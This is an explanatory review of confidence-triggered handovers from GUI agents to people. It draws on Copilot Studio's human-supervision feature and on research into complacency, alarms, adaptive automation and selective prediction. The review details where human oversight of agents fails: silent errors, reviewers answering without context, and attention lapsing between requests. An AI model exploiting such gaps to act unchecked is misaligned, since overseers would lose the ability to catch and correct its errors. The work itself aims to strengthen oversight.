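# Confidence-triggered handover from GUI agents to humans: oversight, complacency and loss of situation awareness

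## What the handover is and what could go wrong with it

A GUI agent, or computer-use agent, is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus on the screen. It reads the screen and clicks, scrolls and types. Some GUI agents work alone until their confidence in the next step is low, then stop and pass a decision or control to a person. This is the handover, and the rule that decides when it happens is the trigger. With a confidence trigger, the agent scores its next step and hands over if the score is below a confidence threshold.

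Suppose a woman wants a train ticket to Leeds for 19 March, on a fare she can change later. She gives the agent the task and goes back to writing a report. The agent opens the rail company's site, fills in the stations, clicks a date in the calendar and selects a morning train. She sees none of this, or at most a small window showing the steps as they scroll past. On the fare page, two tickets fit her instruction, one at £48 with a £15 fee for changes and one at £71 with free changes. The agent stops and sends her a message with the two fares and a box for her answer. She picks the cheaper one, the agent carries on from the fare page, and a few minutes later she receives a confirmation email.

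Now suppose that the calendar opened on April and the agent clicked the 19th without changing the month. That click got a high score, so the agent sent no message. It later asked her a sensible question about the fare and she gave a sensible answer, but she now owns a ticket for the wrong month. The wrong date is a silent error, meaning an error the agent makes without asking for help. If the agent had been about to choose the wrong fare, that would have been a flagged error, because it asked for help with that choice.

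### What the agent does at each step

Microsoft describes the computer use tool in Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents, as a loop. The tool takes a screenshot, reasons about it in light of earlier screenshots and actions, and then clicks, types or scrolls. It repeats this until the task is complete or needs something from the user. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea formally by writing the agent as a policy π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c). At step t, the agent receives an observation o_t, updates its internal state h_t, and produces an action a_t, given the user's goal g and constraints c. For the train ticket, g is the journey, c includes the requirement for a changeable fare, and o_t is what the browser shows at step t. A confidence trigger acts after the agent chooses a_t and before it executes it.

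The agent's observation is partial and may be out of date. Windows change on their own and permission prompts appear after the agent has formed its plan, so even a short delay can make a click land on something other than what the screenshot showed. Chen and colleagues also point out that a small icon or checkbox can have large consequences. A click that confirms a deletion is as easy to perform as one that opens a menu. A trigger based on confidence alone ignores how much harm a wrong step would do, because the score only estimates how likely the step is to be right.

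Errors are common enough to make all this a practical matter. In guidance that was current in mid-2026, Microsoft put the tool's success rate at about 80% on web tasks and about 35% on desktop applications, and listed date pickers among the controls that give it difficulty. It does not break the failures down into those on which the tool asked for help and those on which it did not. (The same guidance rules out financial transactions as an intended use, so the purchase above would be off limits for this particular product.)

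### What sets off a handover

Low confidence is one of several triggers for a handover. *VeriOS* (2025), a paper on agents that query their users, sorts earlier systems by what makes them ask for help. OS-Kairos, a phone agent trained to score its own confidence, asks when the score for a step falls below a threshold. GEM asks when the input looks unlike the data it knows, and Naviplus asks when the user's instruction is ambiguous. Each system has to detect its own difficulty. If it gives a wrong step a high score, or treats an ambiguous instruction as clear, no handover takes place.

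A rule that requires approval for consequential actions needs no such estimate. In September 2026 Microsoft (2026) listed a Copilot Studio feature, still in development, that lets an agent's builder require approval before particular tools run, such as those that send email or process payments. The person can approve the call, approve it for the whole session, or deny it. Microsoft calls this a deterministic guardrail, meaning that it applies whatever the agent's instructions are. GitHub (2026) has a coarser version in its Copilot assistant, which asks for approval before taking control of a desktop application. The user can also choose to always allow an application, which stops further requests for it. A payment rule would have paused the train purchase while the date was on the screen, and the woman could have caught the wrong month if she had read the page before approving it.

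When a credential is missing, the agent stops simply because it cannot log in alone. *InquireMobile* (2025) gives a phone agent an action for calling the user and tests it on 190 instructions, some of which begin with an application that nobody has logged in to. If the agent fails to ask for help at the login screen, the task usually stalls visibly, so the quality of the agent's self-assessment hardly matters. But the person can learn almost nothing from a password request about whether the preceding steps were right.

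The person may also interrupt unprompted. *VeriOS* puts CowPilot, a web agent, in this class because it lets the user decide whether to step in. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes CowPilot as asking for assistance when it gets stuck, though a system can allow both. An unprompted interruption doesn't require the agent to recognise when it needs help, but someone must be watching closely enough to see a reason to interrupt.

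Outside GUI agents, engineers have also tied handovers to a schedule or to the operator's workload. This is adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between machine and operator during the work.

### A deployed example: human supervision in Copilot Studio

*Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available* (Lazrek, 2026), the May 2026 release announcement, lists human checkpoints for low-confidence steps, exceptions and decisions that need an operator's approval. Microsoft's documentation calls this feature human supervision, but still labelled it a preview that month. The model itself generates the requests for human input, typically when a value is missing or the task can plausibly be read in several ways. The documentation mentions no numerical score and no threshold that a customer could set, so Copilot Studio is confidence-triggered only in a loose sense.

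The agent's builder names the reviewers in the settings, and requests go out as Outlook emails. However, Microsoft's documentation notes that only the maker of the tool receives requests and can open the detailed logs. If the tool runs on end users' credentials, the request goes to whoever set up the connection, provided that person is also one of the named reviewers. The email identifies the agent and the tool, states the question and the deadline, and provides a text box and a submit button. For a confirmation, the reviewer types Yes or No. The main fields that Microsoft lists include neither a screenshot nor a history of the run. To see what the agent has been doing, the reviewer has to follow a link to an activity map, find the right action and open its side panel, which is available only if the organisation has switched it on. If nobody replies, the run stays paused until the deadline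 and then stops.

A reviewer who answers directly from the email therefore decides on a step without having seen the earlier ones. In January 2026, reviewers sometimes had no other option. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation warned that reviewers who had not started the run probably would not be able to see its activity.

Microsoft warns that handover requests may fail to appear when a person would have wanted a pause, and may appear when no pause is necessary. It tells customers not to rely on them as a fail-safe or as a way to enforce their own rules. Companies nevertheless use this kind of handover in real work. Lazrek describes Graebel, which manages employees' moves between countries. Its agent reads service orders from free-form emails, checks them against business rules and types them into an in-house program, while exceptions and low-confidence cases go to a person. Lazrek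 mentions a confidence score only for extracting data from the emails, which happens before the agent starts clicking. Lazrek does not report how many orders the agent escalates, or how many wrong ones it enters without escalating.

### What it means to oversee an agent

A person who answers every request promptly may still have little idea of what the agent is doing, so responsiveness is a poor measure of oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, defines oversight as humans monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, usually while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. Its conditions for effective oversight include epistemic access, meaning that the overseer can find out what matters about the situation, and causal power, meaning that the overseer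 can change what happens. A stop button gives the overseer causal power, but it is of little use if they don't know that something needs to be stopped.

For a GUI agent, this means that the person understands the state of the task, notices errors, and can correct them in time, all of which can be tested. An experimenter can pause a run and ask the person what the agent has just done and what it will do next. The experimenter can also plant errors, count how many the person finds, and record whether the correction arrives before, for example, a payment goes through. The EU AI Act calls for similar abilities in people who oversee high-risk systems. The duties listed on the European Commission's *Article 14* page include dealing with anomalies, interpreting output correctly, and overriding or stopping the system.

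In many accounts from research on automation, the first of these abilities that people lose is situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next. The woman with the train ticket would have situation awareness if she knew that the agent had reached the payment page, that the ticket on the page was for April, and that the next click would charge her card.

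The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have not been doing a task are less able to notice when it fails and take it over. According to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, automation turns an active controller into the passive supervisor of a system that very rarely fails, and when it does, the supervisor may have trouble finding the cause and choosing the right response. For example, an agent might enter a clerk's invoices for a year and then halt in the middle of a batch. To finish by hand, the clerk would have to work out which invoices are already in the ledger and remember how to use a form she has half forgotten.

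Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, so someone who seldom checks a system that seldom errs may be using their attention well. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots, describes operators whose systems fail once in ten million hours of use and who tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. A tool that fails one web task in five fails far more often, and its users presumably have enough bad experiences to stay wary. The danger of complacency should grow as agents improve and failures become rare.

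Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how clinicians accept a decision-support system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system classifies a case as normal. The same article reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several other tasks to do, and when they are at the end of a shift. People who delegate work to a GUI agent normally have other tasks to do, which is largely why they delegate.

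### Two routes by which a person can catch an error

While a task is running, a person can correct an error that the agent flags (correction on request) or one that they notice without a flag (unprompted correction).

Correction on request depends first on trigger recall, the share of the agent's errors that the trigger flags. It also depends on compliance, which in alarm research means acting on a system's alarm or request, and on whether the person knows enough to give the right answer. Unprompted correction depends on how much the person avoids reliance, which means leaving a system unchecked while it raises no alarm or request. The woman writing her report relied on the agent completely, and a glance at the booking page would have shown her the month.

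There is a good case for having the agent request correction when its confidence is low and letting the person do other work in the meantime. The review of research on pilots reports that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours, so an instruction to watch every click would fail anyway. Requests might also help with errors the agent does not flag, because each request brings the person back to the task, where they may notice something else that is wrong. But a trigger that flags most errors also gives people a reason to stop looking between requests, and the errors it misses are those where the agent's confidence was high. The article on clinical safety describes how this can happen in a hospital when a usually reliable system confidently and wrongly predicts low cancer risk for a case unlike its training data, and a busy clinician does not question it.

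Oversight under confidence-triggered handover depends on whether people can correct the agent when it requests help, and whether they still correct it unprompted once they have learned to wait for requests. Experiments can measure the two separately.

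## Laboratory experiments on adaptive automation

Researchers proposed adaptive automation largely as a remedy for complacency and out-of-the-loop failures. They had seen these problems mainly under constant automation, where a person monitors a machine whose share of the work stays fixed. A GUI agent that hands some steps to a person resembles adaptive automation, so it may avoid some of these problems, but it does not automatically gain the benefits of adaptive automation. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, lists what designers hoped to gain by passing tasks back and forth: a steadier workload, better situation awareness and vigilance, and manual skills that stay in practice. Experiments support some of these hopes, but under conditions that a handover triggered by low confidence may not meet.

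### Why constant automation causes trouble

The classic argument comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about operators in industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who want to get rid of an unreliable operator still leave that operator every task they cannot think how to automate. The operator must watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, explain that by "irony" she meant a solution that makes a problem larger.

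Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since they can copy down a number without taking it in.

Taking over is hard because skills and knowledge fade when people seldom use them. The operator also may not know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this, and must act on very little information when the plant is behaving abnormally and requires more than ordinary skill. A person who opens an email about the fourteenth step of a GUI agent's task is in a similar position, though a paused browser task is usually less urgent than a problem in a chemical reactor.

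Bainbridge suggested having operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. She also observed that frequent alarms would keep operators in practice, because dealing with them makes operators think about the process regularly. The most successful systems rarely need human intervention, so they may require the greatest investment in operator training. She drew on studies of plants and human skill, and did not test how much hands-on work is enough.

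### Monitoring a machine whose reliability never changes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people and described them as the first evidence that complacency harms performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the main design in detail.

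Twenty-four adults worked on a desktop flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, balanced fuel between tanks by switching pumps, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block included 16 faults, in which a pointer shifted away from the middle of its gauge. When the automation detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. These misses are much like a GUI agent's silent errors because no alert signalled the fault.

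For half the participants, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) for some, and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for others. For the other half, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly. From the second block on, the group with varying reliability caught significantly more of the faults that the automation missed, and after the fourth block they were catching over 80% of them, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of research papers for the US Navy, reports that the constant-reliability group caught about 32% on average, compared with over 75% when people watched the gauges without automation.

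In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. People who were used to constant reliability improved but did not catch up with the others, although everyone had been about equally good at the task by hand during training. To explain this, Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. A device whose reliability varies gives them a reason to keep monitoring it.

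Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency when people had only the gauges to watch. People caught the faults very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise found across many studies that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

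The same review found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. In one comparison from Morrison's collection, eight experienced pilots caught about 70% of the faults by hand and about 55% under automation. They did better overall than 12 non-pilots but showed a similar decline. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, are more hopeful about simulator training that includes examples of automation failures. The two reviews are compatible, because an operator can practise for many hours with a reliable system and rarely see it fail.

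### Whether checking less is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed faults do not by themselves prove complacency. A person with three tasks has to divide their attention, and will miss some faults between looks even if they check each display as often as its past reliability warrants. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often the person should look and show that they look less often.

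How much harm inattention does depends on how good the automation is. Let r be the share of faults that the automation catches, and h the share of the remainder that the person catches. Together they catch

D = r + (1 − r)h.

Suppose that h is 0.32, the average under constant automation. If r is 0.875, D is about 0.92, well above the roughly 0.75 that people achieved by hand. If r is 0.5625, D is about 0.70, so the person and the automation together do worse than the person alone. They do equally well when r is about 0.63.

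The formula also applies to a GUI agent if r is the trigger's recall and the person answers every request correctly. Suppose someone who watched every step would catch 75% of the errors, but waiting for requests makes them as inattentive as the people with constant automation. A trigger that flags half the errors would then leave more errors uncorrected than if the person had watched every step. The detection rates come from experiments with gauges, and people may catch a wrong date on a web page more or less often than a shifted pointer.

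Parts of the experiment support Moray and Inagaki. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but also to supervise the automation. A missed fault reset itself after ten seconds, so missing one can hardly have seemed serious. Neglecting the gauges under those rules was not obviously foolish.

But if people had matched their attention to the error rate, those whose automation missed seven faults in a block should have checked more than those whose automation missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between them, though with only about six people at each level they could easily have missed a modest one. People with constant reliability also did no better at the joystick and fuel tasks than people with varying reliability, so any attention they saved on the gauges did not measurably improve their performance on the other tasks.

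These participants seem to have been poor at judging how much checking the automation needed. This judgement is harder for the user of a GUI agent. Between handover requests, it depends on the error rate on the steps that the agent did not flag, and a user who has stopped looking at those steps has little evidence about that rate.

### Giving the task back for ten minutes

In a 1996 journal article, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy asked whether people would monitor better after doing the job by hand for a while. Morrison's collection also describes the design. Eighteen non-pilots worked on the three-task simulation for three 30-minute sessions, divided into nine ten-minute blocks. In the control group, the automation monitored the gauges throughout. Everyone in the scheduled group took over the gauges for the fifth block, while people in the performance-based group took them over only if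 they had been missing too many faults. After the manual block, a warning appeared and the automation resumed.

During the first four blocks, people in all three groups caught about 35% of the faults that the automation missed. Afterwards the scheduled and performance-based groups did about equally well, and both did clearly better than the control group. Morrison gives the average benefit as about 62%, and O'Hara and Higgins give about 66% for the journal paper. These are probably relative gains, which would mean that detection rose from about a third of the missed faults to somewhat over half. Experienced pilots started from a higher detection rate but also improved after a scheduled manual block.

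The benefit faded with time. In a further experiment, people took over the gauges in the middle of the second and third sessions, and their monitoring stayed better than before the first takeover. The researchers inferred that regular manual periods could keep monitoring at a chosen standard, and that a higher standard would require more frequent periods.

It is unclear why ten minutes of manual work helped. People may have felt more involved. They also had to deal with every fault themselves, including those the automation would normally have handled, so they saw again what faults look like and how they differ from normal readings. Someone who answers one question about one fault sees much less of this.

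Switching too often can itself hurt performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, either the computer or the participant could turn on automatic control of the joystick task for two minutes at a time. The number of switches ranged from 3 to 10 in a 20-minute session, and performance got worse as the number rose. The decline was smaller when participants chose when to switch, although this was a preliminary analysis. O'Hara and Higgins describe a Tetris study in which switching from manual to automatic control, or back, disrupted play.

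Slower switching seems to be harmless. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand, leave it to the automation, and then do it by hand again, in ten-minute blocks. People repeated this sequence four times and showed no significant loss on returning to manual control. But the timing of a GUI agent's requests depends on the task. The agent might make none for a week and then six in fifteen minutes, if it meets an unfamiliar form and its score hovers around the confidence threshold.

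### Levels of automation and recovery from failure

Someone who notices a failure must still be able to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, then took the system away. People who had worked with full automation were slower to decide afterwards and had lower situation awareness. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people still took part in the choice. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to switching from working out an answer to passively receiving one.

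Levels of automation usually refer to a scale that Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, devised. In Prinzel's description, the computer offers no help at level 1, carries out its own suggestion if the human approves at level 5, acts and then informs the human at level 7, and ignores the human at level 10. A confidence-triggered GUI agent works at about level 7 or above between requests for help. When it asks for help, it drops to somewhere between level 2, where it presents the options, and level 5, where it waits for approval.

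In a 2003 experiment summarised by O'Hara and Higgins, David Kaber and Mica Endsley combined different levels of automation with a schedule for turning it on and off. Students tracked and eliminated moving targets while also doing a monitoring task. Their performance on the targets and their situation awareness depended mostly on the level of automation. Performance was best at low levels, while situation awareness was best at intermediate levels. Switching between manual and automated control mainly affected workload and the monitoring task. This suggests that periodically returning control to a person may not be enough to restore situation awareness.

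Two studies in the same review looked at systems that diagnose faults. Lorenz and colleagues (2001) made such a system fail in 10% of trials. People recovered better when it had only guided their own search for faults than when it had made the diagnosis for them. Manzey and colleagues (2008) gave people a similar aid for a simulated spacecraft's life-support system that sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis. People followed the wrong advice about half the time, and it made little difference whether the aid only named the fault, also recommended a repair, or carried out the repair once they approved. Requiring an agent to wait for approval evidently does not guarantee that the person approving will check the facts.

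Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found what O'Hara and Higgins call a routine-failure trade-off. As automation takes over more of a task, the joint performance of person and machine improves while the automation works but gets worse when it fails. The harm from failure grows most sharply at the point where automation moves from helping people understand a situation to choosing actions for them. A GUI agent is well past that point whenever it acts without asking.

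Christopher Wickens, who contributed to this work, had earlier warned against treating the trade-off as a law. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), he describes a 2010 analysis in which more automation did not necessarily make people respond worse to failures. He thinks clear displays and training to expect the unexpected may protect them. If he is right, a handover request that shows the agent's last several steps could work much better than one with only a question and a text box, even with the same trigger.

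### What set off the switches

O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improves task performance but has mixed effects on situation awareness and workload. They found only one study that specifically tested whether it helps people detect and manage automation failures, the 1996 experiment with the ten-minute manual block. Its result was clear, but one study is weak evidence that adaptive automation solves the main problem it was meant to solve. Most participants in the wider literature were students with little training, working on simplified desktop simulations. Several experiments also compared adaptive automation only with no automation, so the benefits they found may come from having automation at all rather than from adapting it.

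Experimenters mostly tied the switches to a schedule, to the operator, or to the operator's workload. A common trigger was a change in the operator's performance. Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) had students supervise several robotic vehicles, and brought in automatic target recognition when the students began to miss changes on a map. These students then detected more changes than those who had the automation all the time, but their situation awareness was no better. Other experimenters used task load, such as the number of targets on a screen. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that this switching itself hurt performance when people were already very busy.

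In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues computed an index of engagement from the strength of different rhythms in the brain's electrical activity, updating it every two seconds. For some of their 40 undergraduates, the index switched a joystick task between manual and automatic control. Each of the others received the same switches as one of these participants, regardless of their own brain activity. The brain-based trigger had no significant effect on performance, but it was associated with better situation awareness among participants whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency.

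Operators can also switch on the automation themselves, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. O'Hara and Higgins describe a study by Kidwell and colleagues (2012) in which people performed better and felt more confident when they made changes to the automation themselves than when the system made them, although their workload was higher. In a second experiment by Bailey and colleagues, people who had to press a button to get ten seconds of automation reported a higher workload and managed fuel less well than people for whom the system made the same switches automatically.

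Almost none of this research uses the machine's own uncertainty as a trigger. O'Hara and Higgins sort triggers into operator commands, operator condition, operator performance, the state of the system, outside events, and combinations of these. A low confidence score could count as a state of the system, but they describe no experiment that used one. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a US Army review of work from 2013 to 2023, still describes adaptive automation as responding to the pilot's physiology and performance, the phase of flight and the type of mission.

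The difference affects when the person gets work. In the performance-based group of the 1996 experiment, people got the gauges back because they had been missing faults, so the manual block came when their attention was lapsing. A confidence score contains no information about the person's attention, and as an agent improves, it hands over less often just when its user is likely to be checking less. But the performance-based rule would be hard to copy, because the experimenters could score people's monitoring only by planting the faults themselves. A company could plant errors in an agent's work to do the same, but Bainbridge warned that operators will not trust a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

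The trigger also affects what kind of work the person gets. A scheduled manual period consists mostly of ordinary work. If the woman with the train ticket booked every tenth journey herself, she would set the month in the calendar, see how the site displays a date, and learn what a normal booking looks like. With a confidence trigger, she gets the fare question because the agent is unsure about that step. She may answer it perfectly for a year without looking at the calendar. Bainbridge remarked that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy ones, and a confidence trigger selects the difficult parts by design. One of the provisional guidelines in Morrison's collection instead recommends automating the harder and less rewarding tasks in a set.

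In Morrison's collection, the benefits of a manual period did not depend on the rule that triggered it. Low confidence could therefore serve as well as a schedule, provided that the person received a long enough stretch of work. For example, an agent that was unsure about one invoice might hand over that invoice and the next ten, instead of asking a yes-or-no question about one field. Frequent small requests might also add up to useful practice, as Bainbridge thought frequent alarms would. These experiments did not test either possibility directly, because their manual period lasted ten minutes and covered the whole monitoring task.

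## Alarm experiments: people who look only when a system calls them

In the experiments on adaptive automation, the gauges stayed on the screen throughout. The woman with the train ticket, however, receives nothing from her agent while it works except requests. She is more like an operator who does other work until an alarm sounds and then turns to the plant.

Alarms are an imperfect comparison for an agent's handover requests. An alarm signals trouble in the world, whereas a request reflects the agent's low confidence in its next step. The agent also goes ahead and clicks when it makes no request, while an alarm that doesn't sound changes nothing. In several of the alarm experiments, people could check an alarm by glancing at a gauge on the same screen, which is far easier than opening an activity log.

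### Reliance and compliance

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), separated compliance with an alarm that sounds from reliance on one that stays silent. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), tie each response to a probability:

- positive predictive value = P(something is wrong | alarm)
- negative predictive value = P(nothing is wrong | no alarm)

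False alarms lower a system's positive predictive value, and missed events lower its negative predictive value. A person who used this evidence perfectly would base compliance only on the positive value and reliance only on the negative one, so in theory false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. For example, if a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, its owner has good reason to respond slowly when it sounds and no reason to check the house for smoke when it doesn't.

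For a GUI agent, a miss is an error that the agent doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a request about a step that the agent had right. Low compliance may look different here, because an operator can ignore an alarm but a paused agent waits for an answer. A user who has stopped taking requests seriously will probably approve them without reading them.

### False alarms against misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a report that became a journal article the next year, tested whether people keep these two responses separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to work out whether its value had left a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. The gauge failed in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had a voice alert that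 was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right in 60% of trials. One caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The experimenters told people in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

Misses affected only reliance, as the theory predicts. People with the miss-prone alert responded to it in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alert. They also watched the gauge when the alert was silent, and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

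False alarms worsened both responses. People with the false-alarm-prone alert took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alarm, compared with 0.91 seconds for people with no alert. They also tracked the target worse during silent periods than people with the perfect alert, which suggests they were checking the gauge even though their alert never missed a failure. Overall, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than people working unaided.

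The 95% is far above the rate in the experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues, where people caught about a third of the faults that constant automation missed. But Dixon and colleagues' participants knew that the alert would miss some failures. It missed four out of five, and the screen flashed red after every mistake the participants made. A GUI agent's user gets no such warning and may not learn of a silent error for weeks.

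False alarms are more noticeable than misses, but this cannot fully explain why they do more damage. Wiczorek and colleagues tested the explanation by making both kinds of mistake equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", and learned after each trial whether they had been right. Making the green cue less reliable did not significantly change how people responded to the red one. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, people stopped relying on the green cue altogether, although it was right 90% of the time.

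Other experiments suggest that misses can affect people more than false alarms do. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use imperfect aids, describes two of them. In Gérard and Manzey (2010), reliance fell by about a quarter when the negative predictive value dropped from 98% to 93%, while a similar fall in compliance required the positive predictive value to drop from 90% to 70%. In Wickens and Colcombe (2007), student pilots watching for air traffic conflicts did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. A needless request from an agent is therefore not always worse than a silent error, and the agent's designer cannot assume that people always tolerate one better than the other.

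People also ignore fewer alarms when they can check them. Manzey and colleagues (2014; also described by Schuler) ran four experiments with a simulated chemical plant. When participants could not check alarms, they ignored many from a system that was often wrong, a pattern known as the cry-wolf effect. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more effort, but a heavier second task made them start ignoring alarms again. A reviewer who gets a handover email without a screenshot is in a position much like that of participants who could not check, the condition in which people ignored the most alarms.

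### When an aid stops helping

Wickens and Dixon (2007) asked how reliable an aid must be to be worth having. According to Schuler, they took 35 results from 20 studies and compared people using a diagnostic aid with people doing the same task by hand. Reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in the benefit. People generally did better with the aid than without it when it was more than about 70% reliable, and worse when it was less reliable than that. People tended to protect their other task, so a bad aid mainly hurt performance on the task it was supposed to help with.

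This 70% does not transfer directly to a confidence trigger. It is the share of all diagnoses that are right, including silences, and laboratory studies usually make failures much more common than they are in real work. If an agent gets 100 of 1,000 steps wrong and never asks for help, its silence is right on the other 900, so by this measure its trigger is 90% reliable even though it flags nothing.

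Schuler's analysis of 22 studies treats alarms and silences separately. People checked during silence about nine percentage points less for every ten-point rise in negative predictive value, the share of silences in which nothing was wrong. They switched from mostly checking to mostly trusting when about 70% of alarms or 60% of silences were correct. The silence figures are uncertain because they come from only two articles. If they are roughly right, an agent that gets 95% of its unflagged steps right is well above the point at which most people stop checking.

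### Alarms that state a likelihood

A confidence-triggered agent already computes a score, which it could show to the person. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested a similar idea, which they called a likelihood alarm display. People tracked a target while monitoring a set of four numbers, and an alert gave either a plain yes or no or one of four levels of likelihood. The likelihood display could improve how people divided their attention between the two tasks, and did not necessarily add to their load. Schuler notes that it outperformed the plain alarm only when tracking was difficult, and that the roughly 8,000 trials came from only six participants. A person busy with demanding work might benefit most from knowing whether the agent making a request is close to guessing or only mildly unsure.

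Which number people are given also seems to matter. In two further studies that Schuler reviews, people used a combat identification aid more appropriately when they knew how often its alarms were right, but telling people what share of faults an aid detects did not improve their performance. The share of faults detected is harder to use. For example, users can't work out from a trigger's recall how often an unflagged step is wrong unless they also know the agent's error rate.

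### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Even people who look between requests may overlook an error if errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening experiment in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

Expertise does not remove the effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe compared how mammographers read the same cancers in everyday practice, where cancer is rare, and in a set where it was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the mammographers missed 30% of the cancers in practice and 12% in the set. The effect can also apply to particular targets within a search. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are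 Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

One cause, at least in some searches, is that people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and respond too quickly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped people find rare targets was an occasional burst of trials with many targets and feedback on each answer, and it also increased false alarms. Those bursts resemble the ten-minute manual block that improved monitoring in the adaptive automation experiments, since both gave people a period of frequent targets or faults.

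Current GUI agents make mistakes far more often than bags contain weapons, so the effect may be weak for now. But a good trigger makes it stronger, because it removes many of the agent's errors from the steps that the person would otherwise check, so errors in those steps become rarer.

### When a model defers hard cases to people

Selective prediction is the laboratory setup most similar to a confidence-triggered handover. A model decides the cases it is sure about and defers the rest to a person. Researchers have usually estimated the joint accuracy of model and person by combining the model's answers with answers people gave earlier while working alone. This assumes that people judge a deferred case as they would any other.

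*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption with wildlife photographs from the Serengeti. The model gave each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal, and deferred to a human if the score fell between two thresholds. The researchers chose thresholds that would raise the human-AI team's expected accuracy while deferring only about 1% of photographs. They estimated that this would cut a month's human work from 302 hours to about three.

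Bondi and colleagues then showed 80 deferred photographs to each of 198 people recruited online. Each photograph came with no information about the model, a statement that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the statement and the prediction. Participants did not know that the model had deferred on all 80. They were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the model and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. The researchers suggest that people took the deferral as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but they did not measure this.

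Showing the prediction lowered accuracy. On photographs the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other three messages. On photographs the model got right, seeing the prediction improved accuracy by about five points, too little to offset the loss. Photographs that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too, so people were least able to reject the model's answer when it was wrong. A GUI agent that asks "Book the 19 April train?" may lead users into the same mistake, and "Which date do you want?" may be safer.

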